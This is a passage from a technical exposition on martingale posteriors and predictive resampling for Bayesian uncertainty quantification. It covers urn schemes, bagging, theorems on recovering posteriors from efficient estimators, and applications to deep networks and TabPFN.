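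The urn is a special case of the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It draws each new observation at random from all the real and simulated observations so far. Bradley Efron's ordinary bootstrap, from 1979, draws a new dataset of the original size from the real data alone. For the coin, the ordinary bootstrap gives a standard deviation of 0.145. Fong and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap imagines other datasets we might have collected, while the Bayesian version keeps the real data fixed and imagines the rest of the population.

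### Three tails in a row

Suppose a coin shows 0 heads in 3 tosses. The frequency is 0, so the first simulated toss must be tails, which leaves the frequency at 0. Every later toss is therefore also tails, so every run gives θ = 0. The martingale posterior is a single point, as if we were certain the coin can never land heads, even though a fair coin lands tails three times in a row one time in eight. Under a uniform prior, the posterior would be Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.163.

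More simulation does not help, because the urn contains only red balls. Adding one white ball and one red ball at the start solves the problem and gives exactly Beta(1, 4). Adding half a ball of each color instead gives Beta(0.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.148. These extra balls act as a prior, and the plain running frequency is the limit as their number goes to zero. Predictive resampling requires no explicit prior, but the choice of predictor has the same effect. Fong and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective, but consider it no more so than the choice of a likelihood.

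Measurements on a continuous scale cause a similar problem. The Bayesian bootstrap only redraws values already in the data, so no simulated value can exceed the largest observed one. Its posterior therefore has no uncertainty about the population's maximum.

### What the martingale condition guarantees

If we choose an arbitrary predictor, its simulated forecasts may never settle down, or they may drift away from what the real data supported. Fong and colleagues rule this out with a condition from Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*. A sequence is conditionally identically distributed if, given the observations so far, every future observation has the same distribution:

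P(Yᵢ₊ₖ ≤ y | Y₁, …, Yᵢ) = P(Yᵢ₊₁ ≤ y | Y₁, …, Yᵢ) for every k ≥ 1

For example, the forecast for the hundredth toss from now must equal the forecast for the next toss. This is equivalent to requiring that the forecasts form a martingale, a property Reason and colleagues call coherence.

Under this condition, the forecasts in each run converge to a limiting distribution, and the observed frequencies converge to the same one. Averaged over all runs, that limit equals the forecast from the real data, so simulation adds spread without shifting the center. Berti and colleagues also prove that the sequence is asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that the order of observations matters less the later they come in the sequence.

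Exchangeable sequences always satisfy the condition, but some sequences that satisfy it are not exchangeable. Berti and colleagues give the example of an urn in which the number of balls added changes from draw to draw. Suppose we start with 7 white and 3 red balls, and after each draw add as many balls of the drawn colour as the urn already holds in total. Drawing white and then red leaves a white share of 0.425, while drawing red and then white leaves 0.675. Because the order matters, this process cannot be Bayesian updating about a coin with a fixed bias. It still satisfies the martingale condition, as does an urn that starts with the same forecast but adds a fixed number of balls each time.

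### Convergence does not determine the spread

A convergent simulation may still have far too much or too little spread. Consider a family of rules that move the forecast toward each new toss by a fraction αᵢ of the distance:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(Yᵢ − θᵢ₋₁)

Here i is the total number of tosses so far, and Yᵢ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Since Yᵢ has mean θᵢ₋₁ in the simulation, the forecast is a martingale for any fractions between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance. If it starts at 0.7 after ten tosses, the variance of its limit is

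0.21 × [1 − (1 − α₁₁²)(1 − α₁₂²)(1 − α₁₃²) …]

| Update fraction αᵢ | Forecast after one simulated head | Standard deviation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no updating) | 0.700 | 0 |
| 1/(2i) | 0.714 | 0.070 |
| 1/i (running frequency) | 0.727 | 0.138 |
| 2/(i + 1) | 0.750 | 0.249 |
| 1/2 | 0.850 | 0.458 |

All five rules give the same forecast for the next toss, converge in every run and have an average limit of 0.7. The last rule ends at 0 or 1 every time, like the forecaster who believed the coin always lands the same way. The martingale condition does not favor the third rule over the others.

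Polson and Zantedeschi prove a general version of this point. The condition fixes the mean of the limit but not its variance, so it leaves the probabilities of runs open. They therefore call martingale posteriors underdetermined. But this criticism applies only to the condition by itself. A fully specified update rule determines the probability of every future sequence, and therefore the spread of the limit.

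Fong and colleagues ran into this problem when estimating smooth densities. Their method replaces the urn with a mixture. After each observation, the new density is the old one with weight 1 − αᵢ plus a bump around the observation with weight αᵢ. They shape the bump with a copula, a function that describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed, so that the density remains a martingale. Weights of 1/(i + 1) worked well for estimating the density but gave too little uncertainty in resampling, so they chose weights that approach twice that size.

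Their proof that the estimated density converges to the true one covers only weights below two fifths of 1/(i + 1), and they suggest that different weights may suit each purpose. They therefore could not tell from good density estimates which weights would give the right spread.

### How the spread behaves in large samples

For parametric models, theory provides a standard choice of step. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* studies the rule

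θ_N = θ_{N−1} + (1/N) I(θ_{N−1})⁻¹ s(θ_{N−1}, Y_N)

where s is the score, the slope of the log-probability of the new observation as the parameter changes, and I is the Fisher information. For a coin, s = (Y − θ)/(θ(1 − θ)) and I = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the rule reduces to the running frequency.

The score has mean zero and variance I(θ) when the observation comes from the model, so step i has a variance of about I⁻¹/i². The variances of the steps after the n real observations add up to about I⁻¹/n, which matches the variance of the Bayesian posterior in large samples. Doubling every step would quadruple the total variance, although the simulation would still converge.

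If we keep the real data fixed and let N grow, each run settles on its own value, and the spread across runs increases to its final size. Collecting more real data, however, narrows the martingale posterior. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, its standard deviation is 0.0145 instead of 0.138.

By a central limit theorem for the first case, the remaining distance to the limit after N observations is approximately normal, so we can stop the simulation early and add a random normal error of the right size. For the coin, stopping at 100 tosses gives a standard deviation of 0.131. The remaining distance has a variance of about θ_N(1 − θ_N)/N, and adding an error with that variance brings the standard deviation back to 0.138.

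In regression, the simulation also needs future inputs, which analysts usually draw from the observed inputs. Under standard assumptions, an ordinary Bayesian posterior for the regression coefficients does not depend on how future inputs arise. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) points out that a martingale posterior can depend on this choice, especially with many input variables, and proposes an update rule that weakens the dependence.

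The martingale condition does not have to hold exactly. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition, under which each update may shift the average forecast slightly as long as the shifts have a finite total. The paper applies resampling to mean-field variational inference, a fast approximation that treats the parameters as independent. Such approximations often predict well but understate uncertainty about the parameters, so they are a good test of whether resampling can recover that uncertainty.

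Battaglia and colleagues' main theoretical example is a normal distribution with several unknown means and correlated measurements. With two means and a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field approximation gives each mean only about 19% of its correct posterior variance in large samples. Its divergence from the true posterior stays at about 0.83 nats however much data we collect. Resampling from the same approximation's forecasts gives a distribution whose divergence shrinks to zero at the rate 1/n². The proof covers only the normal model, but they also report large improvements for linear, logistic and hierarchical regression, using about as much computation as Markov chain Monte Carlo and often less.

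### When the intervals are too narrow

Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, ask how often intervals from a martingale posterior contain the true value over repeated datasets. Two variances determine the answer in large samples. One is the variance of the simulated values around their center, which we can write as S/n. The other is the variance of the center itself from one real dataset to another, V/n. If the center converges to the true value, a nominal 95% interval has coverage

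2Φ(1.96 √(S/V)) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The coverage is 95% only if S = V. This holds in the standard case where the predictor converges to the true distribution and meets some further technical conditions, but a wrong predictor can make S too small or too large.

Estimating the mean of a population demonstrates the problem. The simulation starts from the sample mean and updates it after each simulated observation, as in the coin example, but it draws those observations from a normal distribution with half the variance of the real data. The forecasts still have the right center, and the running mean is still a martingale. The formula gives a coverage of 83%.

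In the experiment, the real data came from either a standard normal distribution or a skewed gamma distribution. For each of 200 datasets, Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of about n^1.5 observations each (1,000 when n = 100).

As a remedy, they propose the bagged martingale posterior. They draw 50 bootstrap datasets, each by sampling n observations from the real data with replacement. They then start 20 runs from each, so the total remains 1,000, and pool the results.

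| Real observations | Normal data, standard | Normal data, bagged | Gamma data, standard | Gamma data, bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.0% | 97.5% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 85.5% | 99.5% | 81.5% | 97.5% |
| 500 | 81.0% | 98.0% | 84.5% | 97.0% |

Bagging works because the starting points vary about as much as the estimate would vary between real datasets. This adds V/n to the variance, making it (S + V)/n, which is never too small in large samples. In the experiment, S is half of V, so the total is 1.5 times the correct variance and the theoretical coverage is 98%. If the predictor had been right, bagging would have doubled the variance and made the intervals about 41% too wide.

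The harm can be much larger in regression. Wang and colleagues simulated 80 datasets with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The predictor assumed constant noise variance. This was correct in half of the experiment, but in the other half the variance was five times as large whenever the first input was far from its average. The starting estimate came from ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients toward zero.

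| Method | Coverage, constant noise | Coverage, varying noise | Average interval length, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale posterior | 90.5% | 78.5% | 0.72 |
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 90.5% | 78.7% | 0.73 |
| Bagged martingale posterior | 91.4% | 92.4% | 2.84 |

These figures are for the nonzero coefficients. The exact Bayesian posterior had nearly the same coverage as the martingale posterior, so the drop comes from the wrong noise model rather than from simulation. Bagging restored most of the coverage but made the intervals almost four times as long. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample of 250 observations contains only about 158 distinct ones, fewer than the number of coefficients. Bagging worked better with a starting estimate designed for mostly zero coefficients, raising coverage from 70.2% to 94.7% while the average interval length grew from 0.36 to 0.90.

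With this second estimate, bagging the martingale posterior took 28 seconds, compared with 23 minutes for bagging the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The martingale version only recomputes the starting estimate for each bootstrap dataset, while the Bayesian version samples from a new posterior each time.

Bagging widens the intervals but does not remove bias. Wang and colleagues tested a resampling method for quantiles. For the 75th percentile of gamma data, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 32.5% and 44.5% of the time, even with 2,000 observations. Bagging raised this to between 81% and 92.5%, still too low, and the estimates remained too high on average. Their guarantee also concerns the value the predictor converges to with unlimited data. If that value is wrong, the intervals will be centered in the wrong place.

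For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, the running frequency gives about the right spread, and bagging would increase the standard deviation from 0.138 to 0.195. Bagging changes nothing for the coin with three tails, because every bootstrap sample of three tails is also three tails, so every run still ends at zero.

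## Recovering the posterior from a near-optimal point estimator

A simulation can end with too much or too little spread, depending on the update rule. Wang and Holmes ask when a point estimator, used as the update rule, gives the right amount. Their target is the posterior with the task distribution as the prior, although in practice nobody knows that distribution. They prove that an algorithm approximately recovers this posterior if its updates are stable and do not drift, and its estimates stay close to optimal as the sample grows.

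### Maximum likelihood on its own simulated data

Suppose ten measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and unit variance. The maximum likelihood estimate is their average. To simulate more data, we draw an observation from a normal distribution centered on the current estimate, include it in the average, and repeat. With j observations so far, the update is

θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ + (z − θⱼ)/(j + 1), with z drawn from N(θⱼ, 1)

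The simulated z has mean θⱼ, so the estimate is a martingale. The difference z − θⱼ has variance 1, so this step adds 1/(j + 1)² to the variance of the final estimate. The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

1/11² + 1/12² + 1/13² + … = 0.095

The flat-prior posterior has a variance of 0.100. The simulated variance is within 5% of that, even though every draw came from a single point estimate and the procedure never represents a distribution over θ.

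The small shortfall arises because the plug-in prediction draws z with variance 1, whereas the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution has variance 1 + 1/j. With the Bayesian variance, each step would add 1/(j(j + 1)), and from j = 10 onward these terms sum to exactly 1/10. The omitted 1/j matters less as the sample grows.

| Real observations | Variance from simulation | Posterior variance, flat prior | Ratio |
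|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0.1000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01000 | 0.995 |

Wang and Holmes show that sequential maximum likelihood is an exact martingale for all exponential families, which include the normal, coin-toss and exponential models. In all these models, the estimate is an average of some function of the data, so the update has the same form.

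### The theorem

The theorem measures error with the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, which is the root-mean-square distance between draws from two distributions when the draws are paired to make that distance as small as possible. For two normal distributions on a line, W₂² is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. In the example above, the means agree and the standard deviations are 0.308 and 0.316, so W₂ is 0.008.

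Now let the true parameter be a draw from the task distribution. Write Vₙ for the average posterior variance after n observations. This is also the average squared error of the posterior mean, the lowest that any estimator can reach. Write Xₙ for the algorithm's excess, which is its own average squared error minus Vₙ. The theorem states that

average of W₂² ≤ e^χₙ [(χₙ + νₙ) Vₙ + Xₙ]

where W₂ is the distance between the martingale posterior and the true posterior, and χₙ and νₙ shrink to zero as n grows. The assumptions also make Xₙ small relative to Vₙ, so the distance becomes negligible next to the width of the posterior itself. A bound that merely went to zero would be worth little, because both distributions narrow with more data and would approach each other even if one were always half as wide as it should be.

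Suppose the means θ in different tasks follow a standard normal distribution. After ten observations, the posterior is centered at 10/11 of the sample average and has a variance of 1/11, or 0.091. The martingale posterior is centered at the sample average itself. The average W₂² between the two is 0.0091, and almost all of it comes from the different centers. This average nearly equals the excess X₁₀, which is 1/10 − 1/11. It is 10% of the posterior variance after ten observations and 1% after a hundred.

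The bound also applies to credible regions, sets that contain a stated share of a distribution's probability. If a region has probability 1 − γ under the martingale posterior and we enlarge it by W₂/√t in every direction, the enlarged region has probability at least 1 − γ − t under the true posterior. This guarantee is often conservative. In the flat-prior example, the 95% interval from simulation has a posterior probability of 94.4% without any enlargement.

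The theorem averages over tasks and datasets, so it allows complete failure on some of them. For example, sequential maximum likelihood still gives a single point for a coin that has landed the same way every time. This is consistent with the bound because such datasets become rarer as n grows.

### What the assumptions require

The proof compares three simulations. The first updates the posterior mean on data drawn from the Bayesian predictive distribution, and by Doob's theorem the mean converges to an exact draw from the posterior. The second applies the algorithm to the same data. The third applies the algorithm to data drawn from its own point estimates, as one would in practice. Efficiency keeps the second simulation close to the first, and stability keeps the third close to the second.

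The approximate martingale assumption limits drift, the average update when the data come from the current estimate. At sample size j, drift can be at most a fraction 1/j^(1+δ) of the posterior's typical width, for some δ > 0. These fractions have a finite sum, so the total drift from n onward, as a share of that width, goes to zero as n grows. Sequential maximum likelihood for a normal mean has no drift.

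The stability assumptions require that a small change in the current estimate or in the new observation change the update only slightly, with a sensitivity that shrinks faster than 1/√j. Similar parameters must also generate similar data. Otherwise, drawing from a point estimate instead of the Bayesian predictive distribution could change the result of the simulation. Finally, if the data came from a parameter θ′ instead of the current θ, the average update must be roughly a linear function of θ′ − θ. For the normal mean, it is exactly (θ′ − θ)/(j + 1).

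The efficiency assumption requires the excess error to be small relative to the posterior variance at every sample size from n upward. If the steps shrink like 1/j, the assumption holds when the ratio Xⱼ/Vⱼ falls at least as fast as some small power of 1/j. Maximum likelihood meets this condition in exponential families with a standard choice of prior, where the ratio falls like 1/j.

The algorithm must also compute each new estimate from only the current estimate and the new observation. A running average does this, but most machine learning methods do not.

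### Why near-optimality alone is not enough

The algorithm that always answers 0 shows no uncertainty in simulation, even when it is close to optimal at the current sample size. With ten observations and task means that have a standard deviation of 0.1, its squared error is only 10% above the minimum. Maximum likelihood is also 10% above the minimum when the task means have a standard deviation of 1, but its martingale posterior has about the right width. After a hundred observations, the excess error is 1% for maximum likelihood and 100% for the constant answer, so the constant answer fails the efficiency assumption.

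Efficiency also fixes the size of the updates, which the martingale condition leaves open. Suppose we multiply every step of the running average by a constant a, so that the estimate moves by a(z − θⱼ)/(j + 1). For a > ½, the large-sample error on real data is a²/((2a − 1)n), while the simulation produces a variance of a²/n.

| Step multiplier a | Squared error on real data | Variance from simulation |
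|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.125/n | 0.56/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| 1.5 | 1.125/n | 2.25/n |
| 2 | 1.33/n | 4/n |

The error is lowest at a = 1, where the simulation also gives the correct variance of 1/n. This is why we can recover the posterior spread from an efficient algorithm even though it outputs only a point estimate.

The same calculation shows how demanding the condition is. The rules with a = 0.75 and a = 1.5 have equal errors, only 12.5% above the minimum, but the first gives a standard deviation 25% too small and the second gives one 50% too large. With a hundred observations, that extra error adds about 0.0006 nats of log loss per prediction to an unavoidable loss of 1.42. A rule with an error only 1% above the minimum could still get the standard deviation wrong by about 10%. Ordinary benchmark scores are too coarse to establish this kind of efficiency, although Wang and Holmes hope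 that users can justify an algorithm by its performance on similar tasks.

### Gradient-descent martingales

Sequential maximum likelihood is closely related to gradient descent. In 2023, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed simulating with the rule

θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ + ηⱼ ∇ log p(z | θⱼ), with z drawn from the model at θⱼ

The gradient here is the score, whose mean is zero under the model, so the rule is a martingale for any step sizes ηⱼ fixed in advance. It needs only gradients, which machine learning software computes automatically. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (Cui and Walker, 2025) develops the theory of such rules.

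According to Wang and Holmes, the 2023 analysis guaranteed only that the variance could shrink like 1/n, and did not cover the shape of the covariance when there are several parameters. Plain gradient steps can get that shape badly wrong. Suppose we estimate two means, one from measurements with variance 1 and the other from measurements with variance 100. For the second, the score is (z − θ)/100, so with steps of 1/j the simulated variance is about 0.01/n, while the posterior variance is 100/n. The simulated standard deviation is therefore a hundred times too small. The same steps give the correct standard deviation for the first mean, so no common step size could make both correct.

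The standard parametric update, also called natural gradient descent, includes the inverse of the Fisher information. This multiplies the score for the second mean by 100 and restores the correct variance. In exponential families, this update is exactly sequential maximum likelihood.

The theorem also applies to some models with more parameters than observations. In exponential families with d parameters, its sample-size condition can hold once n exceeds roughly √d, when the estimate is still poor. With infinitely many parameters, unregularized maximum likelihood can have unbounded error. Wang and Holmes analyze an infinite-dimensional linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, using a regularized gradient update that reproduces the posterior mean on real data. This update has zero excess error, and the squared distance between the martingale posterior and the true one is of order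 Vₙ/n.

### The practical algorithm

For general machine learning methods, Wang and Holmes replace the one-observation update with refitting:

1. Fit the algorithm to the n real observations.
2. Draw a batch of Δn simulated observations from the fitted model and add them to the dataset.
3. Refit the algorithm to all the real and simulated data, starting from the previous fit if that saves time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N simulated observations.
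5. Run the whole procedure K times and keep the K final models as an ensemble.

The ensemble's average is the new forecast, and the disagreement among its members measures epistemic uncertainty. In a regression or classification task, step 2 also requires choosing inputs, and the fitted model then generates their outcomes.

The theory calls for batches of one and an endless simulation. Large batches and early stopping both reduce the spread. If we apply the settings from the experiments to a normal mean, we can calculate how much of the correct variance they would recover:

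| Experiment | Batch size | Simulated observations in total | Share of posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | n/10 | 6n | 81% |
| Gaussian processes | n/4 | 4n | 69% |
| Boosted trees | n/8 to n | n or 3n | 25% to 69% |
| AutoML | n | n | 25% |

With the AutoML settings, the single refit moves the estimate halfway toward the average of one simulated batch, so the standard deviation is half what it should be. Wang and Holmes argue that this does not matter if the aim is only better prediction. For credible intervals, they suggest raising the variance by a fraction Δn/n + n/N. With the settings for Gaussian processes, the increase is 50%, close to the 45% that a normal mean would need.

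Neural networks require another change, because practitioners often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum to avoid overfitting. If we resumed training on the enlarged dataset, the network would continue fitting the old observations too, which would undo the early stopping. The modified objective removes this incentive. For squared error it is

Σ over old data (f(x) − f_current(x))² + Σ over new data (f(x) − y)²

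The first sum pulls the network toward its own current predictions instead of the old outcomes. If training stopped when the network predicted 2.6 for an observation of 3.0, the target for that observation is now 2.6, so only the new simulated data move the network from where it stopped. For other losses, the first sum uses a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation at the current prediction. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the current network always minimizes this sum.

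### Comparison with the bootstrap

Both kinds of bootstrap also fit an ensemble to altered datasets. The ordinary, nonparametric bootstrap resamples the real data. The parametric bootstrap draws n observations from the fitted model, discards the real data, and refits once. For ten measurements with a known variance of 1, the parametric bootstrap gives the estimated mean a variance of exactly 0.100, slightly better than the 0.095 from sequential simulation. In simple models with plenty of data, there is little reason to prefer sequential simulation.

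Wang and Holmes construct two examples where sequential maximum likelihood should do better than the nonparametric bootstrap. In the first, each of n observations is a vector of d independent normal measurements with unit variance, and d is much larger than n. With n = 100 and d = 1,000, sequential maximum likelihood gives a variance of about 1/n, or 0.01, in every direction, which matches the flat-prior posterior. A bootstrap average is a weighted average of the 100 observed vectors, so it can vary in at most 99 directions. Its variance in those directions averages about 0.1, which is ten times too large, and its variance in the other 901 is zero, which implies complete certainty.

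This failure is less serious if we only want an error bar for one coordinate chosen in advance. The bootstrap variance for each coordinate is still about 0.01, because a fixed coordinate mixes directions with too much variance and directions with none. The failure matters for data-dependent combinations of coordinates. The sequential method's advantage also relies on assuming that the noise is independent with unit variance. If that assumption were wrong, resampling real observations could reflect the true noise better.

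The second example concerns a rare group. Each observation belongs to this group with probability ε, each group has its own unknown mean, and n is about 1/(2ε). With ε = 0.01 and n = 50, we expect half an observation from the rare group, so its mean should be very uncertain. The probability that a parametric bootstrap dataset contains no member of the rare group is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 0.61. (The paper misprints this expression as (1 − ε⁻¹)ⁿ.) In those datasets, a slightly regularized estimate of the group's mean returns its default value, so most of the ensemble agrees on a mean that should be very uncertain. The sequential method keeps simulating observations, and by the 300th, 95% of runs include at least one rare case. This share approaches 100% as the simulation continues.

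The argument works only if the simulation includes the rare group at its true frequency. The real dataset also has a 61% chance of containing no rare case. If it contains none and we draw simulated inputs from the observed ones, as several of the experiments do, the simulations will never include the group, just as resampling a run of tails never produces a head.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* also gives theoretical support for the bootstrap. It analyzes an ensemble made by refitting a model many times with random weights on the training examples, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information among the members' forecasts. It proves that this estimate is valid as the sample grows, with either random weights or ordinary resampling. The result does not cover the two examples above, because they have too little data for the number of parameters or for one of the groups.

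### Evidence of better predictions

In their first experiment, Wang and Holmes tuned Gaussian processes, flexible regression models whose settings control how quickly the fitted function can vary. The standard method chooses the settings that make the data most probable, and it can overfit small samples. Using nine datasets with 75 or 300 training points and 50 random splits, they compared their method with the standard one, with the nonparametric bootstrap, and with an ensemble fitted from random starting points. They ranked each method by how many others significantly beat it. Their method had the best average rank on all three measures of error, between 1.4 and 1.6 with 75 training points and 1.1 with 300.

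The comparison with the bootstrap is more mixed than it looks from the ranks. With 75 points, the bootstrap had a lower average log loss on six of the nine datasets, though it did much worse on the other three. With 300 points, it had a lower log loss on only one.

The second experiment tested classification on 30 datasets with at most 2,000 examples each. It used two base algorithms that have no natural Bayesian version: gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, and an AutoML system, which automatically combines tree models and neural networks.

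| Method | Trees: log loss | Trees: accuracy | AutoML: log loss | AutoML: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 0.215 | 90.4% | 0.215 | 91.0% |
| With nonparametric bootstrap | 0.207 | 90.7% | 0.190 | 91.3% |
| With the method of Wang and Holmes | 0.200 | 90.9% | 0.185 | 91.5% |

Averaging several models usually helps, so the bootstrap is a more informative comparison than the base algorithm. Across datasets, the improvement over the bootstrap was significant for both measures with trees, but only for log loss with AutoML. Nearly three quarters of the AutoML improvement over the base algorithm came from two datasets on which the base algorithm sometimes failed badly.

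The third experiment used diffusion models, neural networks that generate data by gradually removing noise, to predict the effect of intervening on one variable in a known causal system. Such an intervention takes the model away from its training distribution. On eight synthetic problems with 100 training points, the method generally produced distributions closer to the truth than the alternatives did. On one problem, its squared distance from the truth was 0.096, compared with 0.154 for a deep ensemble and 0.199 for the nonparametric bootstrap. With 1,000 points, the differences were smaller, and the method had the lowest error on six of the eight problems.

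None of these scores shows that the spread of the ensemble is correct. In the AutoML results, for example, the best predictions came from settings that would recover only a quarter of the posterior variance for a normal mean.

### Evidence on coverage

In the diffusion experiment, Wang and Holmes also computed 90% intervals for the average outcome of an intervention and checked directly how often the intervals contained the true average. The following figures are means over the eight problems.

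| Method | Coverage, n = 100 | Interval width, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Interval width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Holmes | 88% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.19 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 72% | 0.36 | 86% | 0.23 |
| Nonparametric bootstrap | 72% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 29% | 0.11 | 54% | 0.08 |

With 100 training points, the new method was clearly better than either bootstrap. Its intervals were wider on average, mostly because they were about twice as wide on three problems where the bootstraps covered poorly. With 1,000 points, the advantage had almost disappeared, and the method's coverage was only 67% on one problem. The intervention changes the distribution of inputs, so even a good method may not have exactly 90% coverage.

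Good prediction and good coverage did not go together among the other methods. Of these, the deep ensemble predicted best overall, but its intervals were far too narrow. The parametric bootstrap predicted worse than the deep ensemble on most problems but had much better coverage.

Wang and Holmes also tested the theorem in a separate simulation. They generated 100 to 400 related regression tasks, trained a network on them to learn which features mattered, and applied their method to a new task with 5 to 40 observations. They could compare the result with the true posterior because they had created the task distribution. The excess error became small relative to the posterior's width with more pretraining tasks, more data per task or fewer observations in the new task. The distance between the recovered and true posteriors then shrank, as the theorem predicts, and the coverage of the 90% intervals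 approached 90%.

Fewer observations helped because the learned features were slightly wrong, and that error matters less when the posterior is wide. An algorithm can therefore be efficient enough at small sample sizes but not at larger ones, including those that the simulation reaches.

### Deep networks

The theorem does not cover practical deep networks, whose training depends on random starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops, and reuses the same data many times. Wang and Holmes present the algorithm for networks as an extension suggested by the theory and supported by experiments.

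Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) tested gradient-descent martingales on two classifiers in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*. The first had only 20 weights, so they could compare the results with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The second had 47,154 weights and recognized handwritten digits. Its full Fisher information matrix would take about 9 gigabytes to store and be impractical to invert, so they tried simpler ways of scaling the gradient. The table gives the average mutual information between the label and the weights, in nats.

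| Scaling of the gradient | 20 weights | 47,154 weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.0002 |
| Diagonal of the Fisher information, fixed | 0.013 | 1.877 |
| Diagonal, recomputed periodically | 0.014 | 0.174 |
| Diagonal, moving average | 0.020 | 0.908 |
| Full Fisher information, fixed | 0.385 | Not feasible |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.012 | Not feasible |

On the small network, the fixed diagonal scaling came closest to the reference's predictions, although Zhumekenov and colleagues recommend a different version that scales blocks of weights together and gives 0.046. With the fixed diagonal scaling, however, the weights varied about a thousand times less than in the reference, which supports measuring only the parameter differences that affect predictions.

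On the large network, the uncertainty depended almost entirely on the scaling. Without scaling, the martingale posterior nearly collapsed to the starting network. With the fixed diagonal, its uncertainty came close to the maximum of 2.3 nats, and the log loss rose from 0.04 to 0.99, although accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.4%. Zhumekenov and colleagues had also reduced the diagonal steps to 5–8% of their size in the standard theory to keep the simulation stable. The spread was still far too large, although steps this small would make it far too small in a regular model.

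*Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* identifies the same dependence on step sizes as a general weakness of gradient-style updates. The estimates from these updates also depend on the order of the data, so most methods compute the starting estimate separately and use the gradient rule only for simulation. This weakens the link with the theorem, because an efficient starting estimate does not show that the gradient rule is efficient too.

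### Inputs and computing cost

Wang and Holmes regard the choice of an input distribution as a main limitation of their method. They mostly resample the observed inputs, and suggest pretrained generative models for complex inputs such as images. This choice matters most where there are no data. In their Gaussian process example, simulating outcomes at the observed inputs leaves part of the function unchanged, so uncertainty about that part can come only from randomness in the starting functions. The method therefore matches the exact posterior in such regions only if the ensemble members start from random draws from the prior. These draws are similar to the prior functions that improved joint predictions in the Neural Testbed.

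The method also takes much more computation than a single fit. In the diffusion experiment, every ensemble member went through 60 rounds of simulation, each with a tenth of the original number of training steps, so it needed about seven times the training of one network. The boosted-tree ensemble had 50 members, each refitted from scratch in every round. Wang and Holmes suggest that fine-tuning only a small share of a network's weights could reduce the computation for large models.

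## Epistemic uncertainty from pretrained tabular and language models

An in-context predictor, a pretrained network that takes a whole dataset as input and forecasts new cases without changing its weights, avoids most of the computation of refitting. To update it on a simulated observation, we only add a row to its input. This makes predictive resampling possible with large pretrained models, but it gives the right spread only if their forecasts change in the right way as the dataset grows.

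### How a prior-data fitted network learns

A prior-data fitted network is an in-context predictor that learns from artificial datasets. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers wrote a program that generates random prediction problems, mainly from random causal models and random neural networks. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to solve them. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, describe the training in these steps:

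1. Draw a data-generating process θ from a prior.
2. Draw a dataset of inputs x and outcomes y from that process.
3. For each row, show the network the earlier rows and the new input, and have it forecast the outcome.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the log loss, and repeat with a new process.

If the processes were coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of the training sequences that begin with 7 heads in 10 tosses would continue with another head. The log loss is lowest when the forecast matches this proportion, so the network would learn Laplace's rule of succession without computing a posterior. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the posterior predictive distribution.

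Here the task distribution is a program that somebody wrote, so the forecasts are good only if the real problem resembles the artificial ones. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes on several standard test functions. On a smooth function of ten inputs with 100 training points, the Gaussian process's 95% prediction intervals covered nearly every outcome, and TabPFN's were about 20 times as wide. On another function with 400 training points, TabPFN did better, with an interval score of 0.50 against 1.59 for the Gaussian process (lower is better).

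These intervals describe total uncertainty, because the network's forecast has already averaged over θ. For the coin, the network would return 0.667 but not the posterior standard deviation of 0.131. That standard deviation determines how far the forecast should move after another head or tail, so we can learn about epistemic uncertainty from how the forecasts change with the data.

### One forecast and a fixed update rule

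Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, use the network only once, to get a forecast at an input x. They draw an outcome from this forecast, then update the forecast with a copula rule like the one Fong and colleagues used for densities. Each run repeats this for 50 simulated outcomes, all at the same x. The spread across 50 runs gives an interval for a quantity such as the median outcome at x.

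The copula rule replaces the network's own updates for two reasons. Transformers can violate the martingale condition, and their computing time for one forecast grows with the square of the number of rows, so a long simulation would be slow. The copula rule satisfies the condition exactly and takes seconds.

The update fractions shrink in proportion to 1/i^β, where i is the number of observations so far and

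β = 1/2 + 2/(1.1d + 4)

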